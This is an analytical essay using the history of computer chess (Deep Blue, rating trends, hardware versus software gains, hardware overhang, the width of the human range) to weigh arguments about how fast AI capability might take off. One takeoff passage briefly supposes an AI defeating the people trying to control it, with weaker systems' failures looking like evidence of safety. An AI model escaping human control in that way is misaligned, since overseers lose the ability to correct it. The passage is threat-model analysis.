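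A ten-year lead would just reach AI Impacts' threshold, but Christiano compared AlphaZero with a program from 2012, whereas the AI Impacts rule compares each record with the one before it. By his figures for Go, measured in stones, neither AlphaGo system made a ten-year jump: the first was at most a year ahead of the trend, and the later one gained eight years of progress in about two, a jump of six. When a developer improves a system through several versions in quick succession, the rule counts one large advance as several smaller jumps.

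The estimate did not bring Yudkowsky and Christiano much closer. Yudkowsky said that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry with a smooth measure. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find. The AI Impacts project partly supports him, because its researchers deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped. But Grace had already described chess progress as mostly smooth in 2013, so chess was not a blind test. Christiano accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero did. He thought this unlikely because jumps of that size are rare, and become rarer as a technology grows more important and more people work on it.

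## Why did Deep Blue's 1997 victory look sudden?

Deep Blue's victory looked sudden because most people noticed only whether the human or the machine won, and the winner changed in a single week. The Swedish list leaves out large and special-purpose machines like Deep Blue, but the best of these machines had gained about 50 rating points a year since the late 1970s. At that rate, a machine would have matched Kasparov's rating in about 1997.

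### The public reaction

In February 1996, Kasparov lost his first game against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but won the match 4–2. He told reporters that some horizons would be very difficult for a computer to cross (*Chess Master Beats Computer*, Maclean's, 1996). In May 1997, he lost the rematch 3.5–2.5.

The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that more than 300 journalists had accreditation for the rematch. Newsweek's cover called it "The Brain's Last Stand", and some writers predicted that a Deep Blue victory would damage humanity's self-image as much as the work of Galileo and Darwin had. The columnist Charles Krauthammer argued in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) that the machine had won the second game by playing like a human, and compared this to an ape straightening its back. The twenty reactions that Saletan (1997)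 collected for the online magazine Slate included claims that computers were conquering us, that Kasparov had merely lost his nerve, and that chess was a poor test of intelligence, but none was about how fast chess machines had been improving.

Deep Blue's victory surprised specialists too, though mainly because it came sooner than they expected. Most experts had predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six, as he had the year before. Schaeffer and Plaat write that most of the computer chess community did not "(yet)" expect the machine to win.

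### How strong were the machines?

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes how computer chess ratings rose up to 1990. A program from Northwestern University passed 2000, expert level, in 1979. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, passed 2200, the level of a national master, in 1983. By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought, the machine built by Hsu and his colleagues, had a rating of 2552, in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year in both intervals. The article implies that Kasparov's record rating was about 2900, a figure that is apparently so high because American ratings ran higher than international ones. At 50 points a year, a machine rated 2552 in 1990 would reach 2900 in 1997.

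Three ratings are weak evidence of a trend, and the exact match with 1997 is partly luck. If Kasparov's true level on the American scale was 50 points higher or lower, the projected date would shift by a year. But the figures still make a large jump by Deep Blue unlikely.

Deep Blue succeeded Deep Thought, and some of the same people built it after moving to IBM. It combined a general-purpose IBM supercomputer with custom chips that generated moves and evaluated positions in hardware. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine had 216 of these chips in 1996 and 480 in 1997. In its longer searches during the 1997 rematch, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second, compared with 50 to 100 million in 1996 and about 750,000 for Deep Thought in 1990. The team spent most of the time between the two matches on the evaluation function, which grew from around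 6,400 features to over 8,000.

The match scores also give a rough measure of Deep Blue's strength. Rearranging the Elo formula gives

rating difference = 400 × log10(points won / points lost)

In 1996 Deep Blue scored 2 points to Kasparov's 4, which puts it 120 rating points below him. In 1997 it scored 3.5 to his 2.5, which puts it 58 above him. That looks like a gain of nearly 180 points in 15 months, about three times what the trend predicts.

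Six games per match are far too few to measure how much Deep Blue improved between 1996 and 1997. The standard error is 100 to 120 rating points for each match, and about 155 for the difference between them. The scores are therefore compatible with an ordinary gain of about 60 points or, taken alone, with no gain at all. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the machine played much better in 1997, with fewer and less serious errors. They still did not conclude that it was stronger than the best humans, because they thought Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his opportunities.

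The match could easily have gone the other way. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn. In the sixth, he apparently played two opening moves in the wrong order, and he resigned after 19 moves. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. If he had drawn both, he would have won 3.5–2.5, even though Deep Blue would have been just as strong.

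### What had people predicted?

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They had almost no data, and their prediction was off by three decades.

Later forecasters could extrapolate from past progress. In 1986 David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, extended a graph of program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion in 1994, according to Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 1998 by estimating how many moves ahead a champion would have to look and when special-purpose computers would be fast enough, by his later account in an *Information Technology Symposium*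 (2000). Hsu and colleagues thought their next machine might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992", because they planned for it to search a billion positions a second. The manager of the Deep Blue team later admitted in an interview with Horgan (1996), *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that the project had taken longer than expected. Even in 1997 the machine averaged only about an eighth of the planned speed.

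Personal judgements varied much more. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave a date. Their median answer was about 2000 and their mean 2005, excluding at least one answer of "never". Levy said 2014, twenty years later than the date from his own graph. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former champion program Cray Blitz, said 2000. By 1993 he had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020, because programs could not judge whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a burden. Such a pawn has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way. Hyatt was right about this weakness, but it did not prevent Deep Blue from winning in 1997.

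People predicted so many dates that some were bound to be close, and they are more likely to remember their successful forecasts. Still, anyone who followed the ratings in the late 1980s had good reason to expect a computer to beat the world champion in the 1990s.

### How a steady climb produced a sudden result

A match has a winner and a loser, however close the players are in strength. The table below shows how the result of a six-game match depends on the rating gap. Each half point is modelled as a separate contest, so half of all games between equal players end in draws.

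| Machine's rating compared with the champion's | Expected score per game | Chance of winning at least one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lower | 24% | 30% | 1% |
| 100 lower | 36% | 57% | 10% |
| Equal | 50% | 82% | 39% |
| 100 higher | 64% | 96% | 76% |
| 200 higher | 76% | 99% | 95% |

A machine that gains 50 rating points a year takes eight years to get from the top row to the bottom one. Both sides can expect to win some games throughout that time, and the machine improves no faster in the year it first wins a match than in any other year.

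The contest between champions and machines lasted about that long. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003, according to Newborn's *Beyond Deep Blue* (2011). In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, the reverse of Kasparov's score ten years earlier. The same year, a program on the Swedish list passed the human record for the first time. Frederic Friedel, who assisted Kasparov in the rematch, roughly predicted this timescale just after the defeat, when he said that computers would be unbeatable "in five or 10 years", according to Sports Illustrated's *Technology Tangled Up in Blue* (1997).

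The public also judged computers only against the world champion, so it saw little change during the three decades in which they overtook weaker players. Machines reached the level of an average tournament player, a rating of about 1500, in the mid-1960s. In 1988 Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, ten months after Kasparov said "No way" when asked whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000. Kasparov then said that a computer would never beat Anatoly Karpov or himself, according to the Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025). In 1996 Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told Horgan that "any cheap commercial program" would thrash him.

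The public also saw very few games. IBM built Deep Blue to play Kasparov, and the full 1996 machine never played anyone else under tournament conditions. Kasparov had easily beaten an experimental version of Deep Thought in a two-game exhibition in 1989. He beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. These three results would look like a sudden reversal even if the machines' strength had risen at a constant rate.

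Kasparov had little other evidence of Deep Blue's strength. Schaeffer and Plaat say he refused to believe that it could play much better than commercial programs, which were still far weaker than he was. Deep Blue was also partly tailored to Kasparov. Some of its new evaluation features addressed problems the team had seen in his 1996 games, and Schaeffer and Plaat doubted that it had shown it could beat other top players, such as Karpov.

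Money also affected when Deep Blue won. After the 1996 match, the team's manager told Horgan that IBM had a computer in the same building with four times as many processors, but that using it would have stopped all the other research there. A company willing to spend more might have won a year or two earlier, which would have looked like a jump even though it required no new idea.

The second game of the rematch convinced Krauthammer that the machine had something like intuition. Deep Blue had passed up a queen move that won material and played a quiet bishop move, which Kasparov thought only the best human players could find. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the choice to a longer search. The program spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, and found that the queen move gave Kasparov significant compensation, while the bishop move kept the gains without that drawback.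 The basic method was the same, but better calculation had produced a move that looked like strategic understanding.

### Surprise and thresholds in the takeoff debate

Deep Blue shows that public surprise is poor evidence of a jump in ability. Yudkowsky's guess that the chess curve rose a little for Deep Blue is easy to make from memory, because people remember the match rather than the ratings. But surprise can also accompany a real jump. AlphaGo surprised people too, and Christiano estimates that DeepMind's Go programs were years ahead of the trend.

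The match also supports a point on Yudkowsky's side, that smooth progress in ability can have abrupt consequences. *step changes from steady progress*, a set of notes on an essay about horses, makes the argument with steam and petrol engines. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years. Horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, and then about 90% of them disappeared within a generation. The notes add that grandmasters went from winning nine games in ten against computers to losing nine in ten within a decade. This is somewhat too fast for the rate the notes give, 50 rating points a year, at which going from a score of 90% to 10% takes about 15 years if draws count as half a point.

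The threshold is sharper when an outcome depends on many trials. In a 24-game match, the machine's chance of winning would rise from about 2% when it was rated 100 points below the champion to about 97% when it was rated 100 points above. At the rate chess computers improved, that 200-point gain takes four years. In a six-game match, the same gain would raise the chance only from 10% to 76%.

How much warning steady progress gives depends partly on whether computers overtake everyone at the same time. Chess players differ by some 2,000 rating points, so computers overtook them one group after another, and champions could have taken the defeat of weaker players as a warning. If AI overtakes people job by job in the same way, its effects will build up gradually, much as Christiano expects. But if the outcome that matters is a single contest, such as whether an AI can defeat the people trying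 to control it, many failed attempts by weaker systems may look like evidence of safety even as the gap closes.

How sudden a victory looks also depends on the speed of progress. Machines improved by 50 rating points a year, so there were eight years in which they and human champions could both expect to win games. At 500 points a year, progress could have been just as smooth, but that period would have lasted less than ten months.

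## How much of the progress came from faster computers?

Estimates of the share of progress in computer chess that came from faster computers range from about 25% to nearly 90%. The most direct comparison, between two versions of one program released eight years apart, points to roughly a third. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because programmers design each generation of software for the machines of its day, so some of the gain came from the combination of the two rather than from either alone.

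The answer matters for takeoff because hardware and software progress can speed up in different ways. Faster chips need new factories, and computing power has become cheaper at a fairly regular pace for decades. A better algorithm can run on existing machines as soon as someone finds it. If faster chips produced most of the improvement in computer chess, the smoothness of that improvement is weak evidence about what will happen once AI starts to improve software.

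### The value of one more ply

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, one of the builders of Belle, measured the effect of deeper search by playing the machine against itself. Both sides used the same program, but one searched further ahead, so only depth could explain the difference in results. In one series of 20 games, the version that searched three plies scored 4 points against the version that searched four, which implies a gap of about 240 rating points. Each extra ply was worth about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, according to Grace's 2013 report, and less above 2000. Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon also found diminishing returns beyond seven plies in a follow-up experiment, which Regan describes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

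David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a program of that era had to run six times faster to search one ply deeper. A sixfold speedup is about 2.6 doublings, so a gain of 200 rating points per ply works out to 77 points per doubling. Without any change to the software, a program's rating would rise by 39 points a year if computers doubled in speed every two years, and by 52 if they doubled every 18 months. Chess programs actually gained 40 to 50 points a year.

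Faster computers are the usual explanation for the straight line on the rating graph. In *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, Prost (2012) argues that computer speed grows exponentially with time, while the number of positions to examine grows exponentially with search depth. Depth therefore increases by a constant amount each year, and so does the rating.

The calculation accounts for the whole gain without any improvement in software. Levy and Newborn found that the best programs gained 200 points for every ply that hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that software barely improved in eleven years. Most of the leading programs of that period were also rated above 2000, where Thompson's tests predict a gain of less than 200 points per ply. Hardware probably contributed less than the calculation implies, and better software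 made up the difference.

Researchers who disagreed about how quickly the gains from deeper search would shrink made opposite forecasts. In 1990 Hans Berliner, who built the chess machine HiTech, and several colleagues published self-play experiments and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Hsu and colleagues, the builders of Deep Thought, projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies would bring their machine to a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two forecasts. On a chart by Moravec, Deep Blue's predecessor is rated near 2700 at 11 plies and Deep Blue at most 2750 at 13. If each extra ply had added 200 points, Deep Blue would have reached about 3100.

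### Two estimates from the historical record

Grace tried to separate hardware from software using the rating lists available in 2013. Software had clearly improved, because Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, on equivalent hardware. The value of a faster processor was much harder to estimate. After the Swedish list changed its machines in 2008, she could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed, while the usual figure on chess forums was 60. She concluded that the estimates were very noisy but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of all progress. If total progress is 50 points a year, hardware's half is 25 points, which amounts to 38 to 50 points per doubling if speed doubles every 18 months to two years. That is well within the range of her estimates, but the range is also consistent with hardware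 having contributed much more or much less than half.

A later study puts the share much higher. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and search speeds for chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo in 2019. They had both figures for 31 programs and fitted a straight line:

rating = 1078 + 242 × log10(positions examined per second)

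Ratings rise by 242 points with each tenfold increase in speed, or 73 per doubling. This is close to the figure from Belle and to the 200 points per tenfold increase that IBM's team assumed when it planned Deep Blue. Differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

When two causes grow together, a correlation with one also picks up the effect of the other, so that 88% is not the share of progress that faster computers caused. Suppose speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 50 points, while better software independently adds 25 points a year. Hardware and software then contribute equally. But the rating rises by 100 points every time speed doubles, so a line fitted to rating against doublings of speed would have a slope of 100 points, twice the actual effect of hardware, and would explain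 100% of the variation.

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge the problem of shared trends and repeat the analysis using changes from one program to the next. The effect in chess falls to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explains only 3% of the variation. They point out that this test is harsh because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers may need years to adapt to a new machine. Still, the result removes most of the support for a figure as high as 88%. The measure of computing power also partly reflects software, since more efficient code lets the same computer examine more positions per second.

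The cost data suggest that software mattered more after 1997. The price of the systems used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, while ratings kept rising. Some of the fall in price reflects cheaper chips, but the best programs also no longer needed a supercomputer.

### New programs on slow machines

Running programs from different years on different machines avoids the problem that software and hardware improved together. Albert Silver, a writer for the chess site ChessBase, tried this after hearing two strong players say that only the computers, not the chess programs, had really improved in ten years. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) ran a new program, Komodo, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a fast desktop. He had timed Komodo on both machines and found the phone about 50 times slower. Komodo won four games and drew two.

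Six games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the phone clearly had the better program. The desktop was fifty times faster, which is between five and six doublings. If the programs had been equally good and each doubling was worth 60 points, the desktop should have scored about 88%, but it scored 17%. Some readers objected that a program from 2006 cannot make full use of a later processor, so the phone's real handicap may have been smaller.

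*Some fun with Komodo 8*, posted by Laskos on the chess programming forum TalkChess, compares the newer program Komodo with a 2002 version of Shredder. The two were about equally strong when both searched ten plies, but Komodo examined an average of 64,000 positions and Shredder 2.3 million. Shredder also took about twice as long per position, so Laskos estimated that Komodo needed about one-eightieth of the time to play equally well. Because of this efficiency, Komodo won 99 games out of 100 and drew the other when both had the same amount of time.

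Alpha-beta pruning alone leaves each extra ply multiplying the work by about six. Regan explains how programmers got this factor below two, mainly with two further techniques:

- **Late move reductions.** The program ranks the moves with a shallow search, then searches only the most promising ones to full depth and the rest less deeply.
- **Null moves.** The program skips its own turn, so the opponent gets two moves in a row. If the opponent is still in serious trouble, the program needs to spend little more time on that line.

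Unlike alpha-beta, both techniques can miss an important move, such as a quiet one that leads to checkmate. But the extra search depth more than makes up for the occasional mistake.

Software improvements also change how much search depth a program gains from a faster computer. On a machine 64 times faster, an older program whose work grows sixfold with each ply can search 2.3 plies deeper, while a newer one whose work only doubles can search six plies deeper.

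### Could a home computer have beaten Kasparov in the 1990s?

A desktop computer from 1994 could probably have played at Kasparov's level if someone had written the software. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) played 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a strong classical program from 2016, and slowed-down copies of itself, with older programs included for calibration. Hippke then worked out which old processors could examine as many positions as each copy. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 486-DX4, an ordinary desktop processor released in 1994.

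A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but nobody has an algorithm good enough to use them. Hippke estimated the overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. Programmers found the missing ideas gradually, but if someone had found them all at once, programs for home computers would have jumped ahead by about ten years of progress, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

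The 1994 date is uncertain. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) moved it to 1997 by using Stockfish's measured speed on old computers instead of general processor benchmarks. Ordinary programs on home computers reached the same level in about 2006, so the overhang was still around ten years.

But the figures in that post could support an earlier date. Stockfish 8 needed about 80,000 positions a move to play at Kasparov's level. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 a second, so it would have needed 13 seconds a move, and serious tournaments allow about three minutes. However, small memories would have held old machines back, and the original experiment didn't reduce memory along with speed.

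The overhang is smaller for programs that rely on neural networks. Hippke found that one of them, Lc0, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 could reach that rating with about half the computing power. The largest networks would not run on such machines.

Experiments of this kind also count some of the gains from faster computers as software progress. Developers now set the weights in an evaluation function by playing enormous numbers of test games, far more than anyone could have run on the computers of 1994. A programmer with only those computers could hardly have produced Stockfish 8, even though they could have run it.

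### The falling gain from each doubling

Hippke's 2021 post also lists how many points Stockfish 8 lost each time its computing power was halved. The losses from single halvings are noisy, so the table below averages them four at a time.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
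| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 points and the last by 335, so the familiar rule of 60 or 70 points per doubling is right for only part of the range. The curve also varies between programs. Houdini 3, from 2013, still gained more than 70 points per doubling at up to 4 million positions a move, according to Hippke, while Stockfish 8 had dropped below that at about 1 million.

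Part of the decline is probably real, because a program that already detects nearly every tactical threat gains less from searching further. Part comes from the rating scale, because two very strong programs draw most of their games. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that in simpler board games, ratings eventually stop rising however long the program searches.

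The measured effect of faster computers also depends on the choice of scale. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase, ten times the computing power quadruples the ratio of a program's expected score to that of a fixed opponent. But once a program beats every human, more computing power hardly changes its score against them. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion.

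The falling gain makes it risky to convert rating points into computing power. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, uses tests by the Stockfish project to treat a gain of E points as equal to a speedup of

e^(E/142.987)

If each doubling of computing speed adds about 99 points, a software improvement worth 97 points would count as making the program almost twice as fast. At the top of Hippke's table, a gain of 97 points takes 16 times the computing power. The same software improvement therefore looks eight times larger if the comparison uses faster machines.

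Hardware also contributed less over time. If speed doubles every two years, a program that gains 77 points per doubling, as Belle did, improves by almost 40 points a year from hardware alone. Stockfish 8 at modern speeds would improve by about 12 points a year.

### An old program on a new machine

Christiano asked for the opposite experiment, with an old program on a modern computer. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first tried Rebel 6, from a leading family of 1990s programs. Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. A player who never scores has no measurable rating, so the result showed only that the gap was very large.

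Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish, and an eightfold speedup raised the older version's rating by 189 points.

The rating gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests, which exaggerate differences because the program plays only against itself. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that computing power explained 30 to 50% of the progress, and algorithms the other 50 to 70%.

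This calculation overstates the share of hardware. Both gaps compare the two versions on equivalent machines, so they measure the gain from software alone. The total progress from version 3 on a 2013 computer to version 13 on a 2021 computer also includes the 189 points from hardware. Dividing by this total gives a quarter to a third:

| Scale | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Hardware's share |
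|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL rating points | 379 | 189 | 33% |
| Points in Stockfish's own tests | 631 | 189 | 23% |
| Doublings of computing power | 5 | 3 | 38% |

The last row counts doublings instead of using Elo. A factor of 32 is five doublings, and a factor of eight is three. This is probably the most reliable of the three rows, because the rating gaps do not fit the match results very well. If three doublings closed 189 points of a 379-point gap, the remaining two would have to close 190, but each doubling normally adds less than the one before.

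All the games were also limited to 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that the result would hold for longer ones. Other factors seem too small to change the result much. Hippke estimated that databases of solved endgames are worth about 50 points, and that opening books and extra memory matter less.

### Why there is no single percentage

Even perfect data would not give one answer, because some of the progress depended on software and hardware together. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. A technique that only helps when a program can examine millions of positions is in the third part. It would have been useless on a computer from 1980, but a computer from 2020 would play worse without it.

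A made-up example shows why this part causes trouble:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 2400 | 2700 |
| New software | 2850 | 3400 |

The new computer and the new software together add 1,000 points. If the new computer comes first, it adds 300 points and the new software then adds 700, so hardware accounts for 30% of the progress. If the new software comes first, it adds 450 points and the new computer then adds 550, so hardware accounts for 55%. Separately, the two upgrades add only 750 points. The other 250 appear only when a program has both, and the data don't determine how to divide them between hardware and software.

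Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure how much software progress was adaptation to faster hardware. It would test how many times less computing power a modern program needs to beat an old one running on its original hardware, and how many times more the old program needs to beat the modern one running on modern hardware. If the two factors were similar, most software progress would be useful at any scale, but if the second was much larger, much of it would be adaptation.

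He later used Hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about one fiftieth of the computing power. With the old software on modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computation. Software therefore contributed about 5.6 doublings and hardware at least ten, so by this measure hardware accounted for at least 64% of the progress.

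By the reverse comparison, software was far more important. To play at the level of 2015, the old software would have needed so much computing power that Christiano considered scaling it up that far practically impossible.

Hardware accounts for less of the progress in the Stockfish experiment than in the 1995 comparison, partly because the experiment covers a different period. Affordable processors took more than two and a half years to double in speed from 2013 to 2021, while the cost of computation halved at least every two years in the two decades after 1995. The experiment also compares programs at a much higher level of play, where newer software has the advantage of being designed for fast machines.

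Christiano's comparison tests software on hardware that nobody was designing for any more. If developers had spent those twenty years trying to get the best chess out of a 1995 computer, they would probably have saved more than a factor of 50. He accepted that his first test therefore understates software progress.

### What each answer would imply for takeoff

If hardware was the main cause, chess ratings rose smoothly because chips improved smoothly. AI would then advance gradually only as long as its computing power grew gradually, and a company or government that suddenly spent much more on computing could still jump ahead. AI that was good at writing software would not by itself speed up progress much, because progress would still depend on chips.

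Software that runs well on old machines is evidence for a faster takeoff. The ten-year overhang in chess means that computers already in use could have played far better than they did. If the same is true of general intelligence, AI researchers who found several decades' worth of ideas in a few months could use them at once in every existing data centre. Hippke also worries about AI that is expensive to create but cheap to run, because its developers could start very many copies as soon as they had built it.

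In chess, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the speed of the machine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a similar dependence on scale in language models. Training efficiency has improved by factors in the tens of thousands for developers at the frontier of computing power, but by much less for those working with small models. The measured rate therefore depends on the model size at which the comparison starts.

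*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them, automated research cannot turn a sudden leap in algorithms into an unlimited leap in ability, because progress stalls until the hardware catches up. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers simply because their computers kept getting larger. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for, and find, methods that work at that scale.

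The 1995 comparison suggests that a chess team with software from twenty years in the future could have matched the champion with roughly a fiftieth of the computing power. According to Thompson and colleagues, the computing power used for chess grew by 38% a year, so a factor of 50 equals about 12 years of growth. The software would have given the team a large advantage over rivals with similar budgets, but a rival with 50 times as much computing power could have offset that advantage.

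## Does chess show that the range of human ability is wide?

The distance in Elo points from a human beginner to Magnus Carlsen is probably more than half the distance from random moves to the best chess programs. This counts against a well-known argument for fast takeoff, which holds that all people are nearly equal in intelligence and that AI will therefore pass the whole human range very quickly. But practice explains much of the distance between chess players, and the range looks far narrower in other units.

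### The narrow-range argument

Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He writes that people picture a scale running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because those are the only minds they deal with. His own scale places mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and continues far to the right. He reasons that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, so the gap between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

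The essay is mainly about how much room there is above Einstein. It supports a prediction about takeoff only if one also assumes that developers will need little work to get from one mind to another of similar design. Bostrom uses the argument this way in a 2015 talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, in which AI takes many years to reach the level of a mouse and many more to reach that of a chimpanzee. A 2026 forum post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, compares the next stage, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe it, to an express train speeding through a rural station. Bostrom's book is more guarded. According to Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, it follows Yudkowsky in placing the village idiot closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, but also says that a slow takeoff "cannot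 be excluded".

Evidence from evolution gives some support to the added step. Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Large gains in ability did not need exponentially more evolution, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

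AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes how well a mind performs from how much effort it takes to build a machine that performs as well. The diagram does not separate the two. The narrow-range argument bases its conclusions about effort on a third factor, the physical similarity of brains. Chess is useful here because there are records of both performance and effort. Human ratings range from about 800 to 2882, and programs took four or five decades to cross that range.

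### The width in different units

The human range spans 2,082 Elo points. The table converts this range into plies and doublings of speed, using the constant gains that earlier researchers assumed, 200 points per ply or 70 per doubling.

| Unit | Width of the human range |
|---|---|
| Elo points | 2,082 |
| Expected points for Carlsen at his peak for each point a beginner wins | 160,000 |
| Extra plies of search | about 10 |
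| Doublings of speed | about 30 |
| Increase in speed, at six times the work per ply | about 130-fold, a million times over |
| Increase in speed, at 70 points per doubling | about 900 million-fold |

The two estimates of speed, 130 million-fold and 900 million-fold, differ because they are based on slightly different rules. Under either estimate, no developer could cover the range by buying more computers. Ten players could be ranked between the beginner and Carlsen, each scoring about 76% against the one below.

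The actual rating gain per doubling of computing power varies a great deal, though, and better software shrinks the range. In Hippke's experiments with Stockfish 8, raising the rating from 1903 to 2802 took only 16 times as much computing power. Reaching Carlsen's record would take slightly less than one further doubling, so going from a strong club player to the best human takes about a 30-fold increase. If the program also gained 225 points per doubling at lower levels, which Hippke did not measure, the whole human range would span less than a thousandfold increase, which a rich company could buy all at once.

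The width of the human range, measured in computing power, therefore depends partly on the program. If AI researchers reach the bottom of the range with an efficient method, the rest of it may be much narrower for them than it was for chess programmers.

### The room below and above

Yudkowsky's diagram also shows the human range as a small part of the whole scale of ability. In chess, the natural bottom of the scale is a player that picks legal moves at random. Its rating is uncertain because it would hardly ever score against a rated human. If a beginner rated 800 scored 99% against it, its rating would be about 0, and if the beginner scored 99.9%, about −400.

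| Stretch | Elo points |
|---|---|
| Random play to beginner | 800 to 1,200, on these assumptions |
| Beginner to Carlsen's record | 2,082 |
| Carlsen's record to the top of the last Swedish list | 704 |

By these figures, the range of human ability covers between 52% and 58% of the distance from random play to the best programs. Chess programs were below the human range for almost no time. AI Impacts found that what was probably the first complete chess program already played like a beginner.

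The figure of 704 points may understate the space above Carlsen, because frequent draws compress the top ratings and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance. The relative size of the human range also depends on the unit. Stockfish 8 needed about five doublings to get from 1903 to Carlsen's level and about seven more to reach 3302, the highest rating in Hippke's test. The first stretch is more than twice as long as the second in Elo points, but shorter in doublings.

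This contradicts the view that AI has a long way to go to reach the bottom of the human range and then only a very short way to the top. It is consistent with the claim that minds far better than Einstein's are possible.

### Why do people differ so much?

Scott Alexander considered several ways to reconcile the narrow-range argument with the chess record in his Slate Star Codex post.

One explanation, from Grace (2015) in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, is that the cleverest people may have the same brain design as everyone else but fewer harmful mutations. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to improve the design. Grace compares this to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds, because the slow ones have faults, such as a broken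 fuel tank, that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Someone building a car from scratch can't conclude that, once it matches the slowest car in the yard, it will soon match the fastest, because the broken car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one.

One reader objected that computers, too, might improve quickly by becoming better instances of an existing design. Grace replied that the most advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has built, so it would be strange if developers had a good design but only broken copies of it. This reply is convincing for hand-written programs but less so for AI that learns, because developers can train the same design for longer or on better data.

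Her argument undermines the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. AI Impacts acknowledges that if people would vary in any case, their variation reveals little about how fast AI will improve. Evidence for a slow crossing has to come from machines. Alexander also thought that mutations did not solve the main puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed far greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein.

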